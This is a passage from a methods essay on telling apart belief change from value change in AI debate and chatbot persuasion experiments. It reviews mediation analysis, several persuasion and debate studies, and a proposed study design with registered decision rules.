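The reliability figure has to be the one within each group, after adjusting for any characteristics in the regression. Adjusting for judges' pre-debate answers is a good way to deal with hidden traits, but it makes this problem worse. If those answers account for half of the real differences in belief, the remaining variation is 0.4 real and 0.2 noise, so reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

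### Testing only the first step

Many researchers consider these assumptions too strong and avoid formal mediation analysis. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 161 tested for a mechanism, but only 16 of the 161 used formal mediation analysis. About 40% of the 161 used what they call an intermediate outcome test, which checks only whether the treatment changed the supposed mediator.

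Researchers draw two kinds of conclusion from such a test. If the debate changed beliefs, they take this as a sign that beliefs help to explain its effect on verdicts. If it didn't, they conclude that beliefs can't be the explanation. Neither conclusion follows, as two invented panels of 100 judges show. Each judge either thinks the ban would save lives or doesn't, and votes for or against it:

| Type of judge | Thinks the ban saves lives, without and with the debate | Effect of that belief on the vote | Panel A | Panel B |
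|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced, and cares about smoke deaths | No → yes | Changes it to a vote for the ban | 20 | 0 |
| Convinced, but votes on other grounds | No → yes | None | 0 | 30 |
| Put off, and votes on other grounds | Yes → no | None | 20 | 0 |
| Not affected by the debate | Same either way | Any | 60 | 70 |
| **Net change in the number who think it saves lives** | | | **0** | **+30** |
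| **Votes gained through the belief** | | | **+20** | **0** |

In Panel A, the debate has no average effect on the belief, yet it wins 20 votes by changing individual judges' beliefs. In Panel B, it convinces 30 judges but wins no votes by doing so. Knowing that the belief usually makes people vote for the ban wouldn't help, because the 70 unaffected judges in Panel B may care a great deal about smoke deaths and have made up their minds years ago, while the 30 whom the debate convinced may never have taken an interest.

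Blackwell and colleagues add an assumption, monotonicity, that makes one of the two conclusions valid. It means that the debate never moves anyone's belief in the opposite direction, so nobody is like the 20 judges in Panel A whom the debate put off. If the average belief doesn't change, then no individual's belief has changed either, and the debate can't have won votes by changing beliefs. If the debate changed the belief of only 3 judges in 100, it can have changed at most 3 votes that way. But monotonicity doesn't rule out Panel B, so a change in belief still doesn't show that the belief affected the vote.

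Bounds show how much each assumption contributes. Suppose the votes come out like this:

| | No debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it saves lives, votes for | 30% | 45% |
| Thinks it saves lives, votes against | 10% | 15% |
| Doesn't think so, votes for | 10% | 10% |
| Doesn't think so, votes against | 50% | 30% |

The debate raises the vote for the ban from 40% to 55%, and the share who think the ban saves lives from 40% to 60%. Under sequential ignorability, the indirect effect without the debate, δ(0), is the change in belief multiplied by the difference in votes between believers and nonbelievers among people who didn't hear the debate. This is 0.2 × (75% − 17%), or about 12 of the 15 points. If we assume only random assignment, the indirect effect could be anything from −40 to +60 points. Adding monotonicity narrows the range to between −10 and +20, which still includes both zero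 and the full 15.

In *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (2012), Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto point out that data from a single experiment don't show whether an indirect effect is positive or negative. This holds however large the sample is.

Blackwell and colleagues found equally wide bounds in real studies. In Santiago, about 500 students either toured a museum about the victims of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship or didn't. The tour raised the share of students with above-median negative emotions by 46 percentage points and the share with above-median support for democratic institutions by 15. The tour's effect on support through negative emotions could still be anywhere from −22 to +80 points. Assuming monotonicity, which is plausible for this tour, made the range much narrower, but it still included zero.

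Monotonicity is harder to defend for a debate than for a one-sided argument, because one debater is trying to lower the judge's probability. Some judges will side with that debater, and the average probability can rise even so. Distrustful readers may still react against a one-sided argument.

Researchers can test monotonicity by estimating the treatment's effect on the mediator in many subgroups, since an effect in the wrong direction in any of them contradicts the assumption. When Blackwell and colleagues did this for an experiment on prejudice, every mediator had some negative subgroup estimates, and they concluded that the assumption had failed. That conclusion may be premature. The average effects were at most about 4 percentage points, so some subgroup estimates would probably have been negative by chance.

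Applying these results to probabilities is also difficult because the bounds require yes-or-no variables. Blackwell and colleagues therefore split each measure at its median. A judge who goes from 70% to 90% would usually count as unchanged, even though the verdict may have moved a long way. So finding no effect on the split measure doesn't rule out an effect through the original one.

### Setting the mediator by experiment

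Researchers can address the lack of randomisation in beliefs by randomising them as well as the treatment. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto describe four designs for this. In the parallel design, half the sample takes part in an ordinary experiment, and in the other half the researcher randomises both the treatment and the mediator. In the crossover design, each person goes through two rounds. The researcher records the mediator in the first round, then switches the treatment in the second and sets the mediator to its first-round value. The other two designs are versions of these in which the researcher can only encourage people toward a value of the mediator, for example with a fact sheet. They give information only about people who respond to the encouragement.

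But *Learning about Causal Mechanisms* (2011) warns that even randomising both treatment and mediator doesn't identify a mechanism. The second half of a parallel design measures a belief's average effect on votes across all judges, whereas an indirect effect depends on the judges whose beliefs the debate would change. In Panel B, a researcher who assigned beliefs at random might find that they have a large average effect on votes, even though the debate won no votes by changing beliefs.

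If each judge's direct effect is the same at every belief, the parallel design gives the indirect effect exactly, because it equals the eliminated effect (the total effect minus the effect with the belief fixed). The stove judge again fails this condition, as does any judge who comes to care more or less about the outcome because of the debate.

The crossover design needs fewer assumptions about differences between judges, but people remember the first debate, which may influence the second round. With an AI judge, the researcher can remove this influence by starting each round from a fresh copy, but must still give the judge a particular belief. Usually the only way to do that is to state the facts and ask the judge to accept them, which has the problems already described for stipulated facts.

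Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, welcomed the move toward experiments on mediators but argued that even a good experiment leaves some threats to inference about mediation. In the stove case, for example, if the fact sheet on smoke also changes judges' values, the researcher will attribute votes caused by the change in values to the change in belief. Rohrer et al. (2022) reach a similar view about path models in psychology and think that a single study can rarely settle a question about process.

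### Asking different people about the mediator

A newer design avoids asking the same person for a belief and a verdict. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, developed it for conjoint experiments, in which participants judge profiles whose features the researcher varies at random. In the autumn of 2025 they recruited about 4,500 Americans through Prolific to consider imaginary candidates for mayor, and divided them at random into three groups:

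- One group saw each candidate's race, party and other features, and chose between candidates.
- Another saw the same features without the party, and guessed each candidate's party.
- A third also didn't see the party, and chose between candidates.

The researchers combined the second group's guesses with the first group's choices to estimate how much of the effect of race came from what people inferred about party. Participants took 70% of Black candidates to be Democrats, but only 30% of white ones. Among Democratic participants, the indirect effect of being Black rather than white was strongly positive, and among Republicans it was strongly negative. The direct effects of race were much smaller.

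The same calculation works for the stove ban. Suppose the first group hears the debate or doesn't, then reads that the ban would certainly prevent the deaths or certainly wouldn't, and gives a verdict. The second group only says whether the ban would prevent them:

| | Support if told it prevents deaths | Support if told it doesn't | Share of second group who think it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | +20 | −30 | 40% |
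| Debate | +36 | −24 | 70% |

To predict support without the debate, the researcher weights the first row by its own 40%, which gives 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−30) = −10. Weighting the same row by the second row's 70% gives +5, so the indirect effect is 15 points. The debate row gives 0 with the 40% share and +18 with the 70% share. These four verdicts are the same as in the original example, and no judge had to report both a belief and a verdict.

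The method depends on two assumptions that the design can't guarantee. The first, principal ignorability, is that among people with the same measured characteristics, how the debate would affect someone's belief is unrelated to the verdicts they would give. Panel B violates it, because the debate convinced only judges who vote on other grounds. The second is that a fact has the same effect on the verdict whether the judge is told it or works it out. A judge who becomes convinced of the danger over an hour of debate may feel more strongly about it than one who reads a sentence.

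The third group provides a partial check. If both assumptions hold, its average verdicts should match the predictions, which are −10 and +18 in the stove case. In the candidate experiment, many did. But among Democratic participants, the predictions were too low for white candidates and too high for Black ones, so the method probably overstated the effect of race through party. When Aklin and colleagues adjusted for mismatches like these, the indirect effects of race shrank but generally remained significant. The check is partial because it covers only the two verdicts that people can actually give. The other two, 0 and +5 in the stove case, can only be predicted.

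The experiment also suggests that researchers can be misled when they state a fact to some participants and subtract the effect in that group from the effect among the rest. In an earlier study, stating a candidate's party had reduced the effect of political experience, so Aklin and colleagues predicted before collecting data that experience would help candidates partly by changing beliefs about their party. They again found a reduction, but the indirect effects through party were very small. Political scientists are now arguing over a similar comparison. Brian Rathbun and colleagues claimed in 2025 that Americans are reluctant to attack democracies largely because they imagine them as white countries. The effect of democracy dropped when participants learned the country's racial makeup, and Tomz and Weeks dispute how Rathbun and colleagues interpreted that drop.

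A more basic limitation for a debate study is that the design can set beliefs but not values. A researcher can tell judges to assume that the ban prevents 75 deaths, but telling them to care about those deaths at +60 instead of +50 would mean little to most people. The direct effect therefore includes any change in values, along with cues, unlisted outcomes and everything else the debate did to the judge.

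## What experiments on AI persuasion and debate can show

When a chatbot does the persuading, the researcher writes only its instructions, and the model writes new arguments for each participant. Two people in the same group may therefore get different facts and different appeals, which makes it harder to tell changed beliefs from changed values than in experiments with fixed texts. Several recent experiments also measured only beliefs or only values.

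### A claim of lasting value change

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and had them read eight one-sentence scenes. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each scene was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and said how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved.

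After each scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change their rating without telling them it was doing so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four scenes, a different chatbot made small talk about topics like cats and dogs. Participants then rated the scene again, and 47 gave a third rating about two weeks later.

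| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Changed beliefs about the facts could explain some of the shifts in moral judgment that Teng and colleagues attribute to changes in "core moral values" after short conversations with a chatbot. Participants judged scenes described in one sentence, which left out most of the facts, and the chatbot was encouraged to fill them in. It was supposed to make people more lenient by bringing up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone, and stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm and the number of people affected. For example, a participant who decides that a manager's boss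 probably pressured him into making an unfair promotion can rate the promotion as less immoral while caring about fairness as much as before.

The instructions also mentioned proportionality, which is closer to a value, so the conversations probably contained both kinds of argument. Teng and colleagues didn't ask what people assumed about the scenes, so the immorality rating, like other items that mix beliefs and values, can't separate the two. The punishment ratings are little help. They didn't fall significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, which is a bit surprising if people had come to object less to the behaviour, but the chatbot's instructions were about immorality, not punishment.

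The changes in ratings could also reflect regression to the mean. Someone who gives a scene an 8 may have been in a severe mood, or may have answered carelessly in the 13 seconds allowed, and their next rating will probably be lower whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, persuasion and regression would move ratings in the same direction. Participants' first ratings averaged about 6, and scenes that started at 7.48 fell by 0.67. If ratings given two weeks apart correlate at 0.5, regression alone would lower those scenes' ratings by about 0.7.

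The small-talk row in the table can't show regression to the mean, because it averages high ratings, which should fall, with low ratings, which should rise. In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues split the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes of small talk, but the ratings of scenes that people had discussed did. This is decent evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect, though not conclusive, because people can remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, which hides regression.

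By the two-week follow-up, the high small-talk ratings had also fallen (p = 0.005). Teng and colleagues find this reassuring because the ratings that the chatbot had lowered didn't fall significantly further over the same period. But both comparisons start from the second rating. To show a lasting effect, they needed to compare the total fall from the first rating to the third for scenes that started equally high, and they don't report that comparison. If the two total falls were about the same size, the chatbot only sped up a change that would have happened without it.

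The paper also says that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The standardised effect sizes got larger, but the second and third ratings didn't differ significantly in either direction. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every scene would have avoided most of these difficulties, but the program did that only when the first rating was exactly 5.

### Keeping the facts the same

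One way to keep new facts from explaining a change of opinion is to have every chatbot give the same facts and vary only the values it appeals to. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with American defence spending. Their 336 participants rated from 1 to 8 whether the government should spend less or more. They then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot that argued for a cut, argued for an increase or stayed neutral, and rated the question again.

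On average, ratings fell by 0.44 after conversations with the chatbot that argued for a cut, fell by 0.25 after the neutral one and rose by 0.18 after the one that argued for an increase. Only the chatbot that argued for an increase differed significantly from the neutral one.

Wise and colleagues say that all three chatbots delivered the same accurate facts, but their prompts contain no fixed list of facts, and a model arguing for a spending cut will naturally pick different ones from a model arguing for an increase. The participants' comments suggest that this happened. Some liberals who moved toward higher spending had learned from the chatbot about the military's role in infrastructure and new technology. A conservative who moved the same way said that more spending would create jobs. These are expected consequences of a policy, so they count as factual beliefs.

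The value frame didn't vary as intended either. The paper describes one frame as pacifist and the other as fiscally conservative, yet both persuasive prompts instruct the model to use fiscal conservatism. One presents it as a reason to reduce spending and deficits, the other as a reason to support essential spending and avoid excessive cuts. The two chatbots therefore appealed to much the same value but recommended opposite policies. The 0.63-point gap between them shows that a chatbot can move people's views on defence in either direction but, as with any randomised message, it doesn't show how the chatbot changes those views.

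Wise and colleagues also report a "backfire effect" among people whose values clashed with the chatbot's position. They count 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the pro-spending chatbot as cases of it, but according to their own figures, those 32 kept the same rating and only 7 others lowered theirs. Among conservatives, 12 of the 35 who talked to the pro-cut chatbot raised their rating, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance.

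### Taking the facts out

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried the opposite approach and removed the facts to see whether the persuasion survived. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing. A language model condensed the description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot that argued against it. The first experiment compared several versions of the chatbot among 1,290 people:

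| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Persuade with reasons and evidence (baseline) | 10.9 |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Persuade in replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know in advance that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

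Only the last version differed clearly from the baseline, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the baseline conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat, so regression to the mean explains little of the larger drop.

Without facts, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Costello and colleagues warn that the instruction removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail, so the comparison shows the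 value of evidence-based argument as a whole.

They also ran a mediation analysis, which is less convincing than the experiment. They had a model rate how much the chatbot used each of 16 persuasion strategies, then estimated how much each group of strategies contributed to the gap between the versions. Facts and evidence had the largest estimated effect, about 11 points. But the indirect effects add up to about 16 points, while the gap they are supposed to explain is only about 7. These figures are consistent only if the instruction to avoid facts, apart from its effect on these strategies, made the chatbot 9 points more persuasive, which is hard to believe. More likely, the chatbot offered the most evidence against theories that were already the easiest to refute.

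The experiment is better suited than the previous two to separating beliefs from values because it measures a belief, but that also limits what we can conclude from it. Sympathy for the victims of an attack isn't evidence about who planned it, so we should expect an appeal to sympathy to have little effect on that question, even if it might work well on a question of policy. The equivalent in the stove case would be urging a judge to care more about winter deaths and then asking how many deaths smoke causes.

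Costello and colleagues also mention that the fall in belief in their 2024 experiments lasted at least two months. So even if the effects Teng and colleagues found did last two weeks, that wouldn't be a sign that values had changed, since new factual beliefs can last longer.

Costello and colleagues cite two similar findings from politics, both from 2025. Lin and others found that chatbots campaigning in the Canadian and Polish elections were much less persuasive when they couldn't make factual claims. In an experiment on British political issues by Kobi Hackenburg and others, the most effective strategy was telling a model to use large amounts of facts and evidence. Wise and colleagues report that greater persuasiveness in that experiment sometimes came with lower accuracy. A debater could therefore persuade a judge only by changing the judge's factual beliefs and still leave the judge worse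 informed.

### Facts in the conversation and beliefs in the listener

The best evidence on whether AI models persuade people about politics mainly by changing their beliefs comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the protection of trees. The researchers measured support for the petition before and after the conversation, recorded who signed with a name and email address, and asked people how far they agreed that they had learned something new.

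The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, which had 15 combinations of model and instructions, and by 19.7 in the second, which had eight persuasion strategies. The combinations and strategies that made people report more learning also changed their support more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning had almost no relation to the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The instruction to give information about the issue, which greatly increases the number of checkable claims a model makes, was among the best of the eight strategies at raising support but the worst at getting signatures.

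The number of factual claims in a model's message can be a poor guide to how much the listener's factual beliefs changed. Thirty accurate claims about smoke may tell a judge nothing new and only lead the judge to give deaths more weight relative to heating bills. A single well-chosen fact can also change a belief a great deal. In the conspiracy experiment, the shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims than the baseline and lowered belief at least as much.

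Reported learning is closer to what researchers need, but it doesn't measure belief either. Someone who learned only the age of the charity behind the petition can truthfully say they learned something new. They may also say so after hearing a new claim they didn't believe. Or they may have changed their mind for some other reason and decided afterwards that they must have learned something, because learning is a respectable reason to change one's mind. And a judge can raise a probability from 0.4 to 0.7 without learning anything new, by thinking harder about facts they already knew.

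The correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 are also between averages for whole groups of people. If a strategy both informs and persuades many people, both averages will rise, even if the people it persuades aren't the ones who learned something. Checking this would have required asking each person, before and after the conversation, how likely they thought the petition's promised effects were. Even then, a rise would show only that the conversation changed the belief, not that the change in belief persuaded them, which is a limitation of any intermediate outcome test.

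The missing correlation between reported learning and signing is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only eight strategies, a correlation of −0.16 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. The strategies' effects on signing also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation for reported learning to explain. The direct comparison of strategies is stronger evidence, since giving information did best or nearly best on one outcome and worst on the other.

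Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are different processes. They found that the conversations changed support mostly among people who didn't support the petition at first, and increased signing mostly among people who already did. One of their strategies had people plan when, where and how they would act. A supporter could sign after making such a plan without changing any belief about the petition's effects or caring more about them. If a researcher treated the signature as a verdict on the petition and divided the change in signing into a belief part and a value part, both parts could be zero.

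### Inferring changed values from a choice

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, came closer to separating changed factual beliefs from changed values, because they recorded what people valued and which facts they heard. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. On AI policy, for instance, each proposal might affect the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all the effects and the target knows only some, so the persuader has to decide which to reveal.

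In the first experiment, the target was a simple program with fixed values that always chose the proposal that looked best given the facts it had, so only new information could change its choice. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 won 65% of games when it could see the program's information and values, but only 6% when it had to ask for them. Human persuaders won 22% and 29% of games, respectively.

Moore and colleagues designed the games so that learning two particular facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's preferred proposal, while learning all the facts would lead it to choose a different one. A successful persuader therefore changed only the target's beliefs, and did so truthfully, but the target made a choice it would have rejected if it had known everything. In a debate, the opponent could supply the missing facts, but the example shows that a judge can change sides entirely because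 of true beliefs and still make a poor decision.

In the second experiment, people played the target. The researchers told them what to value and paid them for choosing accordingly. In the third, the targets used their own values, which they had reported beforehand by saying whether they would like each outcome to increase or decrease. For every finished game, Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen if it had held the target's values and heard the same facts. These are the results with the games of each experiment combined:

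| Persuader | Target's values | Chose the persuader's proposal | Program would have | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Assigned | 35% | 1% | 34 |
| Human | Their own | 45% | 4% | 41 |
| o3 | Assigned | 58% | 9% | 49 |
| o3 | Their own | 66% | 12% | 54 |

In the third experiment, facts alone would have persuaded the program in only a few games, yet persuaders won about half the games when the targets were people. Moore and colleagues infer that the persuaders had probably changed how much people cared about the different outcomes. But the gap was nearly as large in the second experiment, where people's own values weren't supposed to matter. Part of the gap arose because the program always kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, while people were often willing to go along with the persuader.

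Only the increase in the gap could be a sign that people's own values had changed. The gap grew by 7 points with human persuaders and 5 points with o3, but the standard errors are about 7 and 10 points even if we treat every game as independent, so both true increases could be zero.

The survey of values also poorly predicted what people chose. Moore and colleagues reduced each answer to liking, disliking or indifference, so someone who cared passionately about safety counted the same as someone who slightly preferred it. They then discarded the 224 of 370 completed games in which the target's choice before any persuasion didn't match the survey. The survey matched that choice in 39% of games, while random guessing among the three proposals would have matched it in about a third.

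If the survey barely predicted what people chose before the conversation, a mismatch afterwards is weak evidence that the conversation changed their values. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred values may be inaccurate. Repeating the survey after each game would have given more direct evidence, but only if its questions had predicted choices better.

### Debates with a right answer

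Experiments on AI debate with human judges have mostly used questions of fact. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) chose claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. To find judges with strong opinions, they surveyed people about the pandemic and selected 34 whose views matched the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics.

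In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. For comparison, the same pool of judges had sessions with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Before and after each session, judges said whether the claim was true and gave their confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 sessions with one adviser. The difference was largest among mainstream judges. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% still had it right at the end. Debate also did better among sceptics, but chance could explain the difference. All these sessions came from 68 people, so the results are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

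Rahman and colleagues measured judges' prior beliefs at two levels, their general view of the pandemic and their first answer on each claim, and the two were surprisingly weakly related. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right about 64.2% of the claims and sceptics about 62.0%. Asking for someone's general opinion of the pandemic is evidently a poor substitute for asking what they think about a particular fact. A stove study would probably have the same problem if it asked judges whether they trust environmental science but not what they expect the ban to do.

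The first answer and the confidence rating are good measures of belief, and researchers could use them to study how debate changes beliefs, but they can't detect a change in values. A debater might persuade a judge that cloth masks filter poorly and also make the judge care less about infecting strangers. That judge would give the same answer, with the same confidence, as one who had only learned about masks. The difference would appear only if someone asked both judges whether the city should require masks on buses.

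An appeal to values might also change judges' factual answers, as moral questions did in the survey by Barron and colleagues. If a moving speech about protecting old people makes judges more willing to accept a true claim about masks, their accuracy goes up and they seem to have learned from the debate.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues has the same limit, since it also recorded only answers and confidence. Few people have strong feelings about its obscure technical subjects, so the human judges' values were less likely to affect their answers. Their gain in accuracy is therefore easier to interpret as learning, but the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when judges care about the outcome.

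AI judges don't solve this problem. Rahman and colleagues also had language models play judges with the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the humans. Carro and colleagues found that AI judges weaker than the debaters didn't correct their answers through debate as people did. A model that scores well above the people it imitates isn't judging the way they do, and it might also be more or less responsive than they are to an appeal meant to change priorities.

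Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser but in only 8.6% of debates, presumably because the second debater could point out errors in the first one's claims. The protection debate offers may fail when a debater makes no false claim and only persuades the judge that strangers' health matters less than comfort. An accuracy score would be the same whether or not the opposing debater managed to answer that argument.

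## Designing a debate study and measuring its error rate

None of these experiments measured the same judges' beliefs, values and conditional verdicts before and after a debate and compared the changes with a control group's. A study of the wood stove ban could do this with about 800 judges. To measure how often the study's conclusions are wrong, the researcher would also need arguments whose effect on judges is already known.

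### Setting up the study

The debate question should depend on only a few facts, because every outcome needs its own belief item and value item. To check this, the researcher can have about 50 people hear a pilot debate and write down the reasons for their verdicts. If nearly all of them mention deaths, heating bills or illness from cold, the stove ban is suitable. If they give fifteen different reasons, a narrower question would work better, such as whether to ban stoves in new houses. People who agree on the facts should also still disagree about the verdict, since otherwise a debater has little to gain by trying to change their values.

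The pilot judges also state probabilities and utilities. If the support calculated from these answers matches the chosen side for fewer than about 80% of the judges, the researcher should change the list or the question before paying for the main study.

In the main study, judges answer the belief and value items and give a verdict a few days before the debate, so they are less likely to repeat their answers from memory. A random half also give conditional verdicts then, while the other half give them only after the debate. Comparing the two groups shows whether people are just trying to be consistent.

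The researcher then randomly assigns 400 judges to hear a debate and 400 controls to spend the same time writing their own thoughts about stoves. The debate group should hear many different debates, with each AI system arguing each side equally often, because testing a single transcript would measure only that transcript's effect.

Afterward everyone answers the same questions again. *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) reports that the order of the mediator and outcome questions can change the conclusions of a mediation analysis even when the treatment's overall effect is similar. It recommends randomising the order in most cases. The stove study can use the mix of orders suggested earlier, with most judges answering the belief items first and each judge keeping the same order throughout.

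### Asking again after a month

After a debater spends an hour on winter deaths, the judge may think about little else for the rest of the day. To distinguish this temporary focus from a lasting change, the researcher asks all 800 judges the same questions again some weeks later. There is no agreed interval. Lilley and Wheaton waited one week, Teng and colleagues waited two, and Costello and colleagues found effects on belief after two months. Four weeks is a reasonable compromise, because people may still remember their answers after one week and many won't come back after several months.

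Suppose the average utility of fewer winter deaths comes out like this:

| | Before | Right after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Control | 50 | 52 | 51 |

The debate's effect is 8 points at first and 4 points after a month, so half of it has faded. Each figure is the change since the first session minus the control group's change over the same period. The researcher should also report how many judges in each group came back, because if the debate annoyed some judges into leaving, the two groups are no longer alike.

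A change that fades still matters. People who rely on the verdict, or train debaters on it, will probably use it the same day, and a verdict the judge would have withdrawn a month later is a poor guide to what the judge wants. Fading also doesn't identify what caused the change, because people forget facts too, so the researcher has to check both the probability and the utility items. If the judges still put the probability of fewer deaths at 0.7 but their utilities have returned to 50, they have retained the information and only the effect of the emphasis has faded.

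### A decision rule to register in advance

A researcher who sees the results first can choose which outcomes to drop, how to treat the joint term and which value measure to believe. Registering a rule before the study removes that freedom. The rule needs a smallest change worth caring about, for example 3 points of support. For the belief part and the value part separately, the researcher takes the difference between the debate group and the control group, with its 95% confidence interval, and applies the following:

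| Where the interval lies | Conclusion about that part |
|---|---|
| Entirely above +3 or entirely below −3 | Changed |
| Entirely between −3 and +3 | No change that matters |
| Anywhere else | Undetermined |

A value part of 10 points with an interval from 8 to 12 counts as a change. A value part of 4 points with an interval from 1 to 7 is undetermined, even though it is statistically significant. The results list the joint term on a separate line.

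The result is also undetermined unless two conditions hold. The conditional verdicts, with the old probabilities stipulated, must lead to the same conclusion about values as the ratings do, and calculated support must put at least 80% of judges on the side they chose, as in the pilot.

Without the "undetermined" category, researchers would have to put weak results in another category, and many would write that the debate had no significant effect on values. The debaters would then look harmless whenever a study was too small or used poor items to measure values.

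### One judge and four hundred

The rule applies to groups because individual answers are noisy. In this invented example, the utilities judges assign to fewer winter deaths have a standard deviation of 20 points and a retest reliability of 0.7, so noise makes up 30% of the variance.

Clinical researchers have a formula for deciding whether one patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. *Developing an Emotion- and Memory-Processing Group Intervention for PTSD with complex features*, a study of group therapy for trauma survivors, gives it in this form:

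smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

The √2 appears because both scores contain noise, and the 1.96 sets the threshold so that chance alone should push only 5% of unchanged people past it. For the stove judges, the threshold is 1.96 × 20 × 1.41 × 0.55, or about 30 points. The judge in the running example moved 10 points, from 50 to 60. About half of judges whose values hadn't changed would move at least that far in either direction, so this judge's change can't be distinguished from noise.

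A 10-point difference between arms is easy to detect in group averages. The changes of unaffected judges have a standard deviation of 15.5 points, so with 400 judges per arm, the difference in average change has a standard error of 15.5 × √(2/400), or about 1.1 points. A 10-point difference is about nine times that. If 5% of the variation in judges' changes depends on which debate they heard, the standard error is only 1.2 with 40 debates and ten judges for each, but it rises to 2.0 with four debates and a hundred judges for each.

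An average can stay about the same even when many individual scores change. *Detecting Change in Needs-Supplies Fit Through Reliable Change Methodology* compared two rounds of scores from 202 people. The averages didn't differ significantly, but 148 people had a different score the second time. Some of those differences were surely noise, and the averages can't show how many.

A debate might lead half the judges to care 10 points more about deaths and the other half 10 points less. The average wouldn't move, but the standard deviation of the changes would rise from 15.5 to 18.4. A study of this size could detect that increase by comparison with the control group. The researcher would then know that the debate had changed people's values in both directions, but still couldn't identify most of the judges whose values had changed.

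Averaging more value items lowers the threshold for one judge. If the noise in nine equally good items were independent, averaging them would lower it from 30 points to 10. But a judge's mood affects all nine answers at once, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The formula's 5% error rate may not hold in real data. *Effectiveness of a manual dexterity training program to improve executive functioning* applied the formula to preschool children, and on one dexterity test it classed 5 of the 25 children in the control group as reliably improved. Chance alone should produce that classification for about one child in forty. Children get better with age and practice, and judges may also shift simply because they were asked twice. The debate study should therefore count how many judges in its own control group exceed the threshold.

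### Testing the method on arguments with known effects

A researcher can measure the method's error rate with calibration arguments, which are texts written to change only beliefs or only values. Several writers might produce 20 of each kind. New judges read them and go through the same sessions as the judges in the main study. An analyst then classifies each judge who changed sides, without knowing which texts that judge read.

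The analyst needs a rule for individuals, with cutoffs registered in advance. If only a judge's probabilities moved past the cutoff in the argument's favour, the change counts as "beliefs only". If the utilities did, it counts as "values", whatever happened to the probabilities. If neither did, it is undetermined. Suppose that 200 judges change sides after reading each kind of text:

| Text | Classed as beliefs only | Classed as values | Undetermined |
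|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Values only | 8 | 160 | 32 |

The method detects 160 of the 200 value changes, a sensitivity of 80%, and wrongly reports a value change for 30 of the 200 readers of factual texts, a false-alarm rate of 15%. The undetermined cases have to stay in both totals, because leaving them out would raise the sensitivity to 95% and hide how often the method gives no result. Researchers should also check which texts produced the 30 false alarms. If two of the 20 factual texts account for most of them, the problem is probably in those texts.

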